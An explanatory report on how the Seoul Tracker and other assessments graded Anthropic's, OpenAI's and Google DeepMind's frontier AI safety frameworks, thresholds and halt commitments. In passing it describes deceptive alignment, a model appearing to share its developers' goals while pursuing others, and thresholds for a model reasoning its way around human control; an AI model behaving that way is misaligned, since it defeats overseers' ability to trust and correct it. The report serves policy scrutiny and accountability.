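# The Seoul Tracker's ratings of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

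## What did AI companies promise at Seoul, and how did the tracker grade them?

The Seoul Tracker is a public report card on AI companies' safety policies. The Midas Project, a US watchdog nonprofit, launched it in February 2025 to grade sixteen companies on a promise they had made to the British and South Korean governments in May 2024. Each company had agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. These risks typically include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and a model acting on its own and deceiving the people in charge of it. The sixteen companies included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Google's framework comes from its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

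Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or the Seoul commitments for short, at the AI Seoul Summit, which the UK and South Korea hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. According to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* page, the meeting built on the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The other thirteen signatories were Amazon, Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. All sixteen companies had until the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks.

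A few companies already had a frontier AI safety policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, dates the first such policies to September 2023. Four more companies have joined the Seoul commitments since the summit, but the tracker's results cover only the original sixteen. The UK government was still adding to the list on its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

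### The text of the commitments

AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, has the full text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The first five of its eight numbered paragraphs deal with managing risk and are the core of what a safety framework has to cover.

In **Paragraph I**, the companies agreed to assess the risks of their models throughout each model's life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Assessments should consider what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the company's mitigations work. Mitigations are safeguards meant to lower a risk, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or restricting who can use it. Companies should also consider, "as appropriate", test results from outsiders such as independent evaluators or their home governments.

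**Paragraph II**, the most demanding of the five, covers thresholds. A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a company must strengthen its safeguards or stop. In the Seoul text, it marks the point where a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The companies agreed to set such thresholds, check whether a model had crossed one, and monitor how close it was. They should take advice from trusted outsiders, explain how they chose each threshold, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. The thresholds should also be consistent with relevant international agreements that the companies' home governments have joined.

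Companies have a lot of freedom in how they define a threshold. One might choose a capability ("the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen"), and another an estimate of risk ("the model raises the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack by more than a stated amount"). The closing definitions add one condition: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A threshold described only in adjectives fails this condition, which matters a good deal for the grading.

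Under **Paragraph III**, companies have to set out how they will choose safeguards and put them in place to keep risks within the thresholds. The text's two examples are changing how a system behaves and protecting the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its owner's restrictions.

In **Paragraph IV**, the companies agreed to set out in advance explicit procedures for when a model reaches a risk threshold. Under these procedures, they would continue developing and deploying the model only if they judged that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below the threshold. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could achieve that (the halt commitment).

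Suppose a company has chosen the pathogen threshold above, and its tests show that a new model can guide a novice. The company can then add filters that block biological questions, tighten security around the weights, and test again with those safeguards switched on. If novices no longer get meaningful help, it can release the model. If they still do, and the company has run out of safeguards to try, it must not release the model or develop it further, so continuing to train it for internal use would also break the promise. The weak point is that the company itself sets the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough.

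In **Paragraph V**, the companies agreed to keep investing in their ability to assess risks, define thresholds and mitigate dangers. They should have a process for checking whether existing safeguards are still adequate and for finding new ones, and they should contribute to and learn from emerging standards and research. An outsider will struggle to check much of this from a published policy, since a company can say it intends to invest without giving a figure.

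The last three paragraphs concern accountability and openness. In paragraph VI the companies promised to follow the first five, with assigned responsibilities and enough resources. In paragraph VII they promised to be publicly transparent about all of this, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. In paragraph VIII they promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the models, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

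Two passages outside the numbered paragraphs also affect how far the commitments bind the companies. One limits the commitments to frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company that had fallen behind could argue that most of the paragraphs didn't apply to any of its models, although it would still have had to publish a framework. The other passage lets companies change their approach as the science develops, if they publicly disclose the change and explain why. The commitments are also voluntary, and the text doesn't provide for penalties or inspections.

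### The Midas Project and its two scales

The Midas Project checked whether the companies kept their promises. Its founder and executive director, Tyler Johnston, came from animal advocacy, and its launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum cited as a model the campaigns that pushed American food companies to give up eggs from caged hens. Advocates had threatened to expose individual companies that fell short of their customers' expectations, and the companies had then competed to look better. Johnston thought that regulation was the most promising answer to AI risk but was coming too slowly, and that public pressure could help in the meantime. The group's first major campaign called on Cognition, a start-up that makes an autonomous coding agent, to publish a policy on evaluating risks. The Seoul Tracker applies the same approach to sixteen companies.

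The Midas Project, which graded the companies, is a campaigning organisation. At the time of the launch post, Johnston was also a volunteer and board member for PauseAI, a group that wants a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. But the Midas Project says on its donation page that it takes no direct corporate contributions from companies in the industries it monitors, or money from their leaders. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI later served a subpoena on Johnston's group, nearly identical to one it had served on another advocacy organisation, Encode. OpenAI said it was preserving evidence for its legal dispute with Elon Musk and looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. The subpoena came after the February grades, so it can't have influenced them.

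The tracker gives each company a fulfilment verdict and a letter grade. The verdict is fulfilled, partial or unfulfilled, depending on whether the company did what it promised, as judged on five "red line" components. The grade, from A to F, rates the quality of the company's framework. This description of the scales comes from a third-party mirror of the tracker's site, and the overall counts come from the group's press release.

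A company could fulfill the promise and still deserve a poor letter grade. Suppose a company publishes a three-page framework on the eve of the Paris summit. It promises to test every major model before release and sets its threshold at "an unacceptable danger to the public". It will apply "appropriate safeguards" to any model that reaches the threshold, withhold any model it can't make safe, and review the policy once a year. A lenient grader would mark the promise fulfilled because the framework has a sentence on each component. But the letter grade should be poor, because nobody inside or outside the company could say which test result would stop a release.

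A stricter grader could object that this company hasn't fulfilled its promise either, because the Seoul text requires a threshold that can be assessed, and nobody could assess this one. The Midas Project seems to have been more lenient. In its press release of 19 February 2025, the Midas Project (2025) described risk thresholds as vague and incomplete across all the companies, but said that some of them had fulfilled every component. These two statements are consistent only if a vague threshold still counts as a threshold for the fulfilment verdict and lowers the company's letter grade instead.

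The five components are probably paragraphs I to V, but the surviving record doesn't settle it. The number fits, and paragraph VI groups those paragraphs together when the companies promise to adhere to "I-V". However, "red line" is the Midas Project's phrase and appears nowhere in the commitments. It suits the thresholds and the halt commitment well, but it suits the promise of continued investment rather badly. A grader could also have reached five by leaving out paragraph V and splitting paragraph IV into the procedures and the halt. The press release refers to "every component" without listing them.

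### The results

Ten of the sixteen companies did not publicly fulfil every component of their Seoul commitments. The companies also received letter grades for quality. Anthropic got the highest, a B-, and six companies got an F, so even a company that did everything it promised got a middling grade at best.

The Midas Project named three of the ten companies that fell short: Meta, Mistral AI and xAI. Its press release doesn't list the companies that got an F, but METR's later survey allows a guess. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, ten of them original Seoul signatories. The six signatories missing from METR's list are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. If they had published nothing ten months after the deadline, they had presumably published nothing when the Midas Project graded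 them, and an F would be the expected grade. The number of missing signatories could still match the number of Fs by coincidence, since the two organisations may have differed on what counts as a framework.

Meta got a failing verdict on fulfilment even though it had published a framework just before the summit, so the verdict depended on more than whether a document existed. Johnston, who posts on the forum LessWrong as tylerjohnston, had criticised that framework for promising security measures only as far as they were "technically feasible and commercially practicable". He thought this amounted to a promise to act when it was in Meta's interest. He had a similar worry about Google, which had written that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. He asked whether policies with disclaimers like these "really count as fulfilling a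 commitment".

His question is fair, and the wording of the commitments supports him. Paragraph IV requires a company to halt if it can't keep the risk below its threshold, with no exception for cost or competitors' actions. A company could reply that it promised only to publish a framework, which it did, and that the text allows approaches to evolve. But the text also requires the company to explain each change in public, whereas a standing disclaimer excuses it in advance.

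When Johnston announced the tracker on LessWrong, on the first day of the Paris summit, he told readers not to take the grades too seriously and to treat the report card as "one opinionated take". He said he judged the quality of the commitments as written, and their implementation only where there was evidence of it. Some of the policies were only days old, so there can't have been much evidence, and the grades mostly reflect the quality of the documents. They are weak evidence of how carefully a company was testing its models at the time.

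Johnston was gloomy about the results. He saw little urgency or rigour, and thought the policies differed mainly in "how vague they can be while claiming to manage risks". Supporters of safety frameworks had hoped that companies would compete to have the best one, or that the frameworks would be a trial run for regulation, from which lawmakers could later adopt whatever worked. Johnston asked for feedback on anything the report card had missed and planned to update it as companies released or changed their policies. Each grade therefore applies to one version of a framework, and the published totals date from 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline.

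## How did Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind score, and why?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all fulfilled their Seoul commitments, according to a third-party record of the tracker's verdicts. Anthropic's B- was the highest letter grade, so OpenAI and Google scored no higher.

The published totals fit these verdicts. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, cites the tracker as finding that six firms had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The Midas Project likewise counted ten companies that missed at least one component. But ITU doesn't name the six firms that fully met the commitments, so the verdicts on individual companies come only from the third-party record.

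### The tracker's reasons

The Midas Project's press release credited "many companies", including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing risks that safety experts had warned about. It listed biological weapons, cyberattacks, model autonomy and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing different ones. The three companies' frameworks didn't cover all four risks equally well.

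Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) had one threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and another for models that could automate AI research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic listed cyberattacks among the capabilities that needed more investigation, and promised to test for them before or after release. The policy addressed deceptive alignment only indirectly. If a model could automate AI research, Anthropic expected to require a strong argument about the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals.

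OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had thresholds for CBRN, cyberattacks, autonomy and persuasion. OpenAI tested for deception under persuasion, which mostly concerns a model's ability to change what people believe. This differs from deceptive alignment, since a model could write excellent propaganda on request without having hidden aims. Google DeepMind came closest to what the press release describes, because its Frontier Safety Framework had a separate part on deceptive alignment, with thresholds for a model's ability to use reasoning to get around human control.

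The Midas Project named OpenAI in its criticism of vague and incomplete thresholds, and the companies' policies support that criticism. Most of OpenAI's CBRN levels depend on phrases like "meaningfully improved assistance", and Anthropic's CBRN threshold depends on whether a model can "significantly help" someone. Two testers could look at the same results and disagree about whether the help was significant. One of OpenAI's cyberattack levels does suggest a figure, since it describes a model that more than doubles the speed of skilled attackers on key tasks.

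OpenAI admitted that its levels were "speculative" and left the details of its tests to a scorecard, which it planned to update often. That was reasonable for a young science, but it made the framework hard to check on its own. Anthropic left out a threshold for persuasion because it thought the capability wasn't yet well enough understood. Gaps like these may have lowered the grades, but the press release doesn't explain any individual grade.

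### The three frameworks in February 2025

The three companies wrote their frameworks at different times. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's RSP applied at the deadline, since Anthropic lists it as effective from 15 October 2024 and the next version from 31 March 2025. Anthropic wrote in it that the policy helped satisfy the Seoul commitments. OpenAI published its framework on 18 December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit, so it can't have written it with the commitments in mind. The framework was still a "beta" at the deadline, almost fourteen months later. OpenAI announced a replacement only on 15 April 2025, according to a copy of the notice on Longterm Wiki, a reference site. Google DeepMind published the second version of its framework on 4 February 2025, six days before the deadline.

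The table below compares the three frameworks on the first five paragraphs of the Seoul commitments. It is based on the text of the frameworks and doesn't reproduce the tracker's findings.

| Seoul promise | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **I. Assess risks** | Full testing after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements | Testing at least every time effective compute doubles, with and without safeguards | Regular early-warning tests, with alerts set to go off before a model reaches a threshold |
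| **II. Set thresholds** | CBRN weapons and automated AI research; cyberattacks under review | Four levels, from low to critical, for each of four risks | "Critical capability levels" for CBRN, cyberattacks, AI research and deceptive alignment |
| **III. Choose mitigations** | A fixed standard for preventing misuse and another for security | Whatever brings the remaining risk down far enough, plus security suited to the model's risk before safeguards | Recommended security levels, plus a written safety argument before general release |
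| **IV. Halt if mitigations fail** | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards, but temporary measures can stand in | No release above medium risk, no further development above high | A pause is one possible response; adoption may depend on other developers |
| **V. Keep investing and improving** | Plans to define further thresholds and invites outside feedback | A dedicated team, and a continuing search for unknown risks | Presents its protocols as its current understanding |

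Effective compute measures how much a company has put into training a model, combining the raw amount of computation with improvements in algorithms. As the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* summarises it, OpenAI's testing interval was the tighter of the two numerical ones. If a new model had three times the effective compute of the last one tested, OpenAI would have had to run its tests again, while Anthropic would have had to only if six months of improvements had built up or the official in charge of its policy had asked for a full assessment.

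How often a company tests its models shows little about what it will do after a bad result, though. The same forum post approved of OpenAI making development and release depend on test results, but expressed hope that the company would lower its thresholds in the finished version. Frequent testing is less useful if a model has to become very dangerous before the results affect what the company does.

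### Help with biological weapons

All three frameworks covered the danger of a model that could, before any safeguards, give a biology undergraduate substantial help in making a known pathogen. But the companies would have handled such a model differently.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic would first have checked whether the model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. If it was, staff would have had to work out how someone would most likely use it to cause harm: who might attack, what route they would take and where they would get stuck without the model's help. Staff would then have tested whether the model could get attackers past those obstacles. The tests had to leave some margin, because people can make a model more capable after it is released or stolen.

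A model reached the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a CBRN weapon and deploy it. If Anthropic couldn't show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. This is a strength of the policy because tests for dangerous capabilities often give unclear results, and a company under commercial pressure has a strong incentive to interpret them as showing that its model is safe.

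The example model would very likely have triggered the requirements of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic would have had to show that its safeguards could withstand persistent attempts at misuse and that it could protect the model's weights from theft by non-state attackers. It would also have had to confirm, in a follow-up assessment, that the model didn't need the next level, ASL-4. But Anthropic was still working out which capabilities would require ASL-4, so it had no finished threshold to use in that assessment.

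Anthropic promised that if it couldn't meet ASL-3 immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". It could use temporary measures, such as blocking the model's answers on certain subjects. If those weren't enough, it would have to withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI would have tested versions of the model that it had tuned for the dangerous task, to see the worst the model could do, and then run the same tests on a version with safeguards. Its threshold was close to Anthropic's. Risk was "high" if a model meaningfully improved the ability of anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create a CBRN threat, or if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. Risk was "medium" if the model helped experts create a known threat.

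The example model would have scored high before safeguards, so OpenAI would have had to tighten security against theft and find safeguards that lowered the score to medium before release. Anthropic's policy set a standard for the safeguards, whereas OpenAI looked at the danger that remained with them in place. OpenAI's method is closer to what people care about, but it depends heavily on how hard testers try to get around the safeguards.

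If the score stayed high, OpenAI couldn't release the model but could keep developing it. OpenAI had to stop development only at "critical", the level at which a model could help anyone create a known CBRN threat, help an expert create an exceptionally dangerous new one, or make such a threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI defined deployment as release for "external impact", so the limit on deployment apparently didn't stop its own staff from using a high-risk model. Anthropic's deployment standard covered employees as well as customers.

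Whether this arrangement satisfies the Seoul halt commitment depends on which level counts as the threshold. If it is the high level, OpenAI allowed itself to keep developing a model it had failed to make safe, which paragraph IV forbids. If OpenAI had one threshold for release and another for development, there is no conflict. The second reading is fairer, because the Seoul text lets companies set their own thresholds, and a model that nobody outside the company can use is less dangerous than one on sale. Such a model could still be stolen, a risk that OpenAI's security promise was supposed to address.

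#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind would have run early-warning tests and drawn up a response plan if they raised an alert. Its threshold was a model that could assist people with few resources significantly enough to substantially increase their ability to cause a mass-casualty event. This wording puts more weight on the final harm than OpenAI's does, which makes the threshold harder to test. Testers can't stage a mass-casualty event, so they have to measure how much the model helps with individual steps and estimate the rest.

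For the example model, Google DeepMind would have had to develop safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk was acceptable. A corporate governance body had to approve the safety case before general release. If no adequate safeguards existed, the response plan might include pausing deployment or development. Google DeepMind listed stopping as one of its options, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had each committed to stopping at a certain point.

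### Johnston's criticisms of the three companies

Johnston made separate complaints about each company in posts on LessWrong, not in the press release. Some of the complaints are stronger than others.

The most serious criticism was about Google's disclaimer that it might not adopt its own protocols unless others did the same. Google called the safety of frontier AI a global public good, and argued that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless every developer of similarly capable systems applies them. It therefore wanted people to read these safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

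Google has a point, particularly about security. If two companies have equally dangerous models and only one protects its weights, a thief will steal from the other. But the argument doesn't support all that Google concluded from it. A second careless company still gives attackers another chance, and one model may help them more than the other. The argument also doesn't apply to a company that is ahead of its competitors, since no other model yet offers attackers the same help.

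The clause fits poorly with the Seoul text. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the halt commitment as a strong promise that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure to deploy. A promise that lapses when competitors behave worse can't do this, because much of that pressure comes from competition. Google would have broken the halt commitment outright only by going ahead with a model that it couldn't make safe, and Google didn't say in the clause that it would. But paragraph IV also requires companies to set out explicit procedures in advance. Google made its procedures conditional on competitors adopting similar protocols, without saying how many competitors had to do so or how similar the protocols had to be. On a strict reading, this falls short of paragraph IV even if Google never uses the exemption.

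The tracker still recorded Google's commitment as fulfilled. Johnston had raised the same objection to Meta's framework, and Meta failed. So a disclaimer alone can't have been the reason Meta failed. Either Johnston thought Meta's disclaimer was worse, or Meta's framework had some other fault.

Johnston's complaint about Anthropic was much milder. In the same comment, he asked whether Meta's and Google's promises were more like Anthropic's "non-binding anticipated safeguards for ASL-3". He said that would be fine, but he wished the companies would label them that way. He was citing Anthropic as a company that had been open about which of its plans were firm.

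Anthropic used looser language about its methods. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* describes plans to prevent misuse with several layers of protection, including real-time monitoring, rapid response to incidents and attempts by testers to break the safeguards before release, but it doesn't commit the company to a particular design. The obligation to meet the ASL-3 standard was firm, however, and in February 2025 Anthropic was still applying the lower ASL-2 standard to its models. Under Paragraph III of the Seoul commitments, companies are to explain how they will choose and apply safeguards, which they can do without fixing every technical detail in advance. The vagueness makes Anthropic's promise harder to check, but it doesn't break the commitments.

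A better objection to Anthropic's text is that it left open some requirements, not just methods. The policy required at least ASL-3 security for a model that could automate AI research. Anthropic said it expected to need stronger protection, capable of stopping theft by states, and would specify the requirements once a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. This comes closer to a gap under paragraph III, because the safeguards for one of Anthropic's two thresholds were partly undecided.

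Johnston criticised OpenAI's conduct. On 5 December 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. It also published a system card, a report on the model's safety tests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz then pointed out a problem with the card's results, and OpenAI revised the card. According to the revised card, OpenAI had run its Preparedness Framework tests on a near-final version of o1, and outside testers had also used that version when they tried to provoke dangerous behaviour. OpenAI had run some of its other safety tests on the version it released.

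OpenAI explained that the two versions shared the same base model and differed by small improvements in following instructions and formatting answers. The company had judged that the earlier results still applied. It launched another improved version of o1 on 17 December, which the card didn't cover.

In Paragraph I, companies promise an assessment before they deploy "that model or system". Read literally, this means the released version, which OpenAI's tests did not cover. But companies adjust their models constantly, and requiring a full set of tests after every small change would be unworkable. OpenAI's own framework tied testing to large increases in effective compute, and these changes were presumably nowhere near that large. If OpenAI described the changes accurately, the gap in testing weakened its assessment but did not break the promise. Some doubt remains, because a model that follows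 instructions better may also be more useful to someone who gives it harmful instructions.

The way OpenAI corrected the record looks worse than the testing. Johnston found that it had made the changes quietly and left the web page's "last updated" date at 5 December. The card dated the new explanation to 19 December, but archived copies showed that it first appeared between 6 and 7 January 2025. This conflicts more clearly with the promise of public transparency in paragraph VII than the testing does with paragraph I. Johnston called these issues small in practice, but he was frustrated because he saw the current period as a "dress rehearsal" for much more powerful AI, and OpenAI was already struggling to follow its own framework.

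## Do other assessments rank the three companies the same way?

Other assessments mostly agree with the Seoul Tracker, which gave Anthropic its highest grade but left the order of OpenAI and Google DeepMind unclear. Two assessments by other nonprofits put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third, while an academic study of an earlier set of promises puts OpenAI first. These assessments had more judges or finer scales than the Seoul Tracker, so they show where each company gained and lost points.

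### Scores for the written frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, their paper for SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria based on standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each criterion from 0% to 100%. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers divided the first round of scoring between them, and two others checked the results for consistency.

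| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 22% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 21% | 28% | 21% |
| Reducing risks with safeguards | 41% | 38% | 27% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 12% |
| **Overall** | **34%** | **33%** | **20%** |

The median company scored 18%. G42 (24%) and Meta (21%) scored between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

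Anthropic did best on governance. It had an executive in charge of the policy, a trust outside the board that received its safety reports, and a way for staff to report violations anonymously. It did worst on analysing risks, partly because it hadn't yet said what protection an ASL-4 model would need. Risk analysis was also OpenAI's weakest area, although its score of 28% was the highest of the twelve. OpenAI did put numbers in one threshold, which AI would meet by producing a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping that up for several months. OpenAI's best area was safeguards.

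Google DeepMind did best on safeguards too, and earned credit for matching its security levels to particular capabilities. Its governance score was very low because the framework referred to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. The version the tracker graded, which Tyler Johnston read in February 2025, had named three councils, so the score is weaker evidence about that version. Anthropic and OpenAI had also updated their frameworks by the time Stelling and colleagues scored them.

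Anthropic leads OpenAI only because of its governance score. The four areas count equally, and without governance OpenAI would be ahead by about 33% to 29%. A few different judgement calls could also close the overall gap. Scores in the middle of the scale move in steps of 25 points, so moving about three criteria of average weight by one step each would be enough.

The study also helps check the tracker's verdict that all three companies fulfilled their commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 50% on whether they would halt development if their safeguards fell short, and Google DeepMind scored no more than 25%. OpenAI hadn't said that it would withdraw a model already in use, and Anthropic was firmer about pausing training than about deployment. These scores suggest that the tracker rated promises of quite different strength as "fulfilled", though they don't prove that any company broke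 the Seoul commitments.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria let them check whether a framework described a process, but not whether the process was any good. A company could score well for defining a threshold even if the threshold was too high to catch a dangerous model.

### A panel's view of the companies as a whole

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it into 37 indicators in six domains, including current harms, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded the domains they knew about, and the institute averaged their grades. The indicators had no fixed weights.

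Anthropic got a C+ overall, with 2.66 points on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI got a C with 2.28 points and Google DeepMind a C with 2.01. One passage in the report gives OpenAI a C+, but the results table and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) both list a C. The order was the same in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which Anthropic had the best score in every domain. By 2026 OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic in one domain, risk assessment, because it tested for a broader range of dangers and worked with a wider variety of outside testers.

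In the safety frameworks domain, which is closest to what the tracker graded, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Reviewers found Anthropic's framework the most detailed. They objected that OpenAI's leaders could override the company's safety advisory group, and that Google DeepMind hadn't made clear who had the authority to decide. They also criticised all three for weakening earlier promises to pause.

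These grades only partly corroborate SaferAI's, because the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for this domain from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence. However, the panel did its own grading, reviewed newer versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, and still ranked the three companies in the same order.

The panel isn't entirely detached from the arguments over AI companies either. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, is the founder and president of Encode, the advocacy group that OpenAI sent a subpoena similar to the Midas Project's. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and it keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether any one reviewer was unusually harsh on a company. Averaging the grades limits each reviewer's effect, which is an advantage over a report card with a single author.

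### A different set of promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores sixteen companies on eight commitments that companies began making to the US government in July 2023, ten months before the Seoul summit. The scores are based on 30 yes-or-no questions, answered using what each company had made public by the end of 2024. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0% and Google with 76.7%. The average was 53%.

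OpenAI earned 25 points out of 30, Anthropic 24 and Google 23. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the answers. The whole team settled the disagreements, about seven per company, by discussion. With so many disagreements, a one-point lead is weak evidence that OpenAI kept its promises better than Anthropic did.

Still, the order might differ, because the White House commitments asked for different things than the Seoul ones. They asked companies to have testers attack their models, pay outsiders for finding flaws, watermark images and audio, report on their models' abilities and limits, and support research on problems such as climate change and cancer. They didn't ask for thresholds or a promise to halt. A company that did everything on that list but never said what test result would stop a release would do very well on the White House commitments and fail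 the central part of the Seoul ones.

Anthropic's strengths also counted for less here. Its trust and its executive in charge of safety policy helped its SaferAI rating, but the White House questions had little to do with how a company makes decisions. Individual points depended on specific practices. Only Anthropic got the point for a programme to detect insider threats, and Google was one of two companies to get the point for giving its trust and safety teams real authority. OpenAI got neither point but made up for this elsewhere in the assessment.

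Some points were also easy to earn. Companies that made no image or audio models got the watermarking points automatically, and every company got a point for belonging to a US government consortium where members could share information. A score of 80% on this rubric therefore doesn't mean that a company did 80% of what matters for safety.

### Publishing a framework and following it

The tracker's fulfilment verdicts are the same for all three companies, but in 2025 the Future of Life Institute rated them differently on how far each had implemented its framework. All three had published their frameworks. The institute listed Anthropic's as "substantially implemented" and OpenAI's as being implemented, but couldn't tell how much of its framework Google DeepMind had implemented.

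Anthropic's better result came from its own answer to the institute's survey. To choose "substantially implemented", a company had to say that most of the policies, processes and safeguards in its framework were working. A confident company could therefore score better than a cautious one that had made the same progress. Companies with vague frameworks also have an advantage, because a company that has promised very little can truthfully say it has done everything it promised.

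The 2026 edition shows how unreliable these answers can be. The Future of Life Institute kept the same descriptions for Anthropic and OpenAI and listed Google DeepMind's implementation as in progress. But Google DeepMind had chosen "fully implemented" in the survey, adding that this covered what was required by its policy and the risks it had detected. The institute doesn't explain the difference. The 2025 list shows a published framework for Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai, but the 2026 list shows none.

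All of these assessors rely mostly on what companies choose to make public. Their scores will be too low for a company with careful staff but a sparse policy, and too high for one that ignores its good policy. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share test results and then released Grok 4 without a report on the model. They defend their approach by arguing that companies should document these practices publicly so that outsiders have something to hold them to. That is a good argument for grading documents, but the grades still don't measure conduct. The Future of Life Institute also says it has to assume official reports are truthful.

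Even a careful reader of public documents will miss things. Google DeepMind told the institute that it made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and the release, and that the model's summary card didn't mention them. The company said its fuller safety reports do give such details. An outsider who had only the card couldn't have known about the changes, a problem similar to the one with OpenAI's o1.

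A third-party compliance review would help here. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a review in which an independent reviewer checks whether a company is following its own framework. The reviewer could read internal reports, interview staff, and inspect monitoring systems and code. One method is to turn each promise into something the reviewer can check. If a company has promised to test every major model before release, the reviewer would ask for the test records, compare their dates with the release date, and find out whether the company changed the model between testing and release. Staff may also tell a reviewer about problems they haven't raised with senior management.

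How much an outside review adds to the tracker depends on the reviewer's access. In the most minimal version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm looks at public documents and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place, which would add very little. In the most thorough version, the reviewer also sees internal reports, technical systems and day-to-day operations, and the company publishes a summary of the findings.

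Reviewers with thorough access might leak security details or help someone steal a model's weights, and the reviews take up staff time. An inaccurate review could also give people false confidence. Homewood and colleagues suggest tracking which files reviewers open and limiting each person's access, as other sensitive industries do.

Passing a compliance review would support a fulfilment verdict but not a better letter grade, since a company can follow a weak framework. Judging whether the framework is good enough requires what Homewood and colleagues call an adequacy review. According to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic had committed to compliance reviews roughly once a year, but these covered only whether it followed its procedures. OpenAI had promised outside checks on its security and some of its safeguards, but not on whether it followed its framework as a whole. Google DeepMind had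 made no commitment to an independent audit.

### How far the order holds

Google DeepMind's third place is the most consistent result. It scored lowest or joint lowest of the three in all four of SaferAI's areas and in all six domains of the 2026 Index. It was close behind only in the White House study, where it scored one point below Anthropic. A reader who cares mainly about firm written commitments has good reason to rank it below the other two.

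The order of Anthropic and OpenAI is less certain. Anthropic leads in assessments that weight governance and openness heavily, and its lead is wider in the Index than in SaferAI's study. OpenAI does better on identifying and analysing risks, and is narrowly ahead on the White House promises. It was reasonable for the tracker to give Anthropic the top grade, but other sensible criteria could have put OpenAI level or slightly ahead.

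Grades from different assessments aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's 34% from SaferAI would be an F in most American schools, but it was the highest score among the twelve companies. SaferAI compared new AI policies with the standards of nuclear power and aviation. Even a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored only 54%.

Letter grades can also be misleading within a single scale. A C+ in the Index starts at 2.3 points, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02 and got the same C as Google DeepMind, which scored 0.27 points lower. Anthropic got a B- both from the tracker in February 2025 and for its framework in the 2026 Index, but different judges graded different versions of its policy, so the matching grades don't show that the policy stayed equally good.

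## Would the ratings still hold after the companies rewrote their frameworks?

All three companies have rewritten their frameworks since February 2025, so the Seoul Tracker rated versions that no longer apply. The biggest change is to the halt commitment. Anthropic, which had the highest grade, has moved furthest from it.

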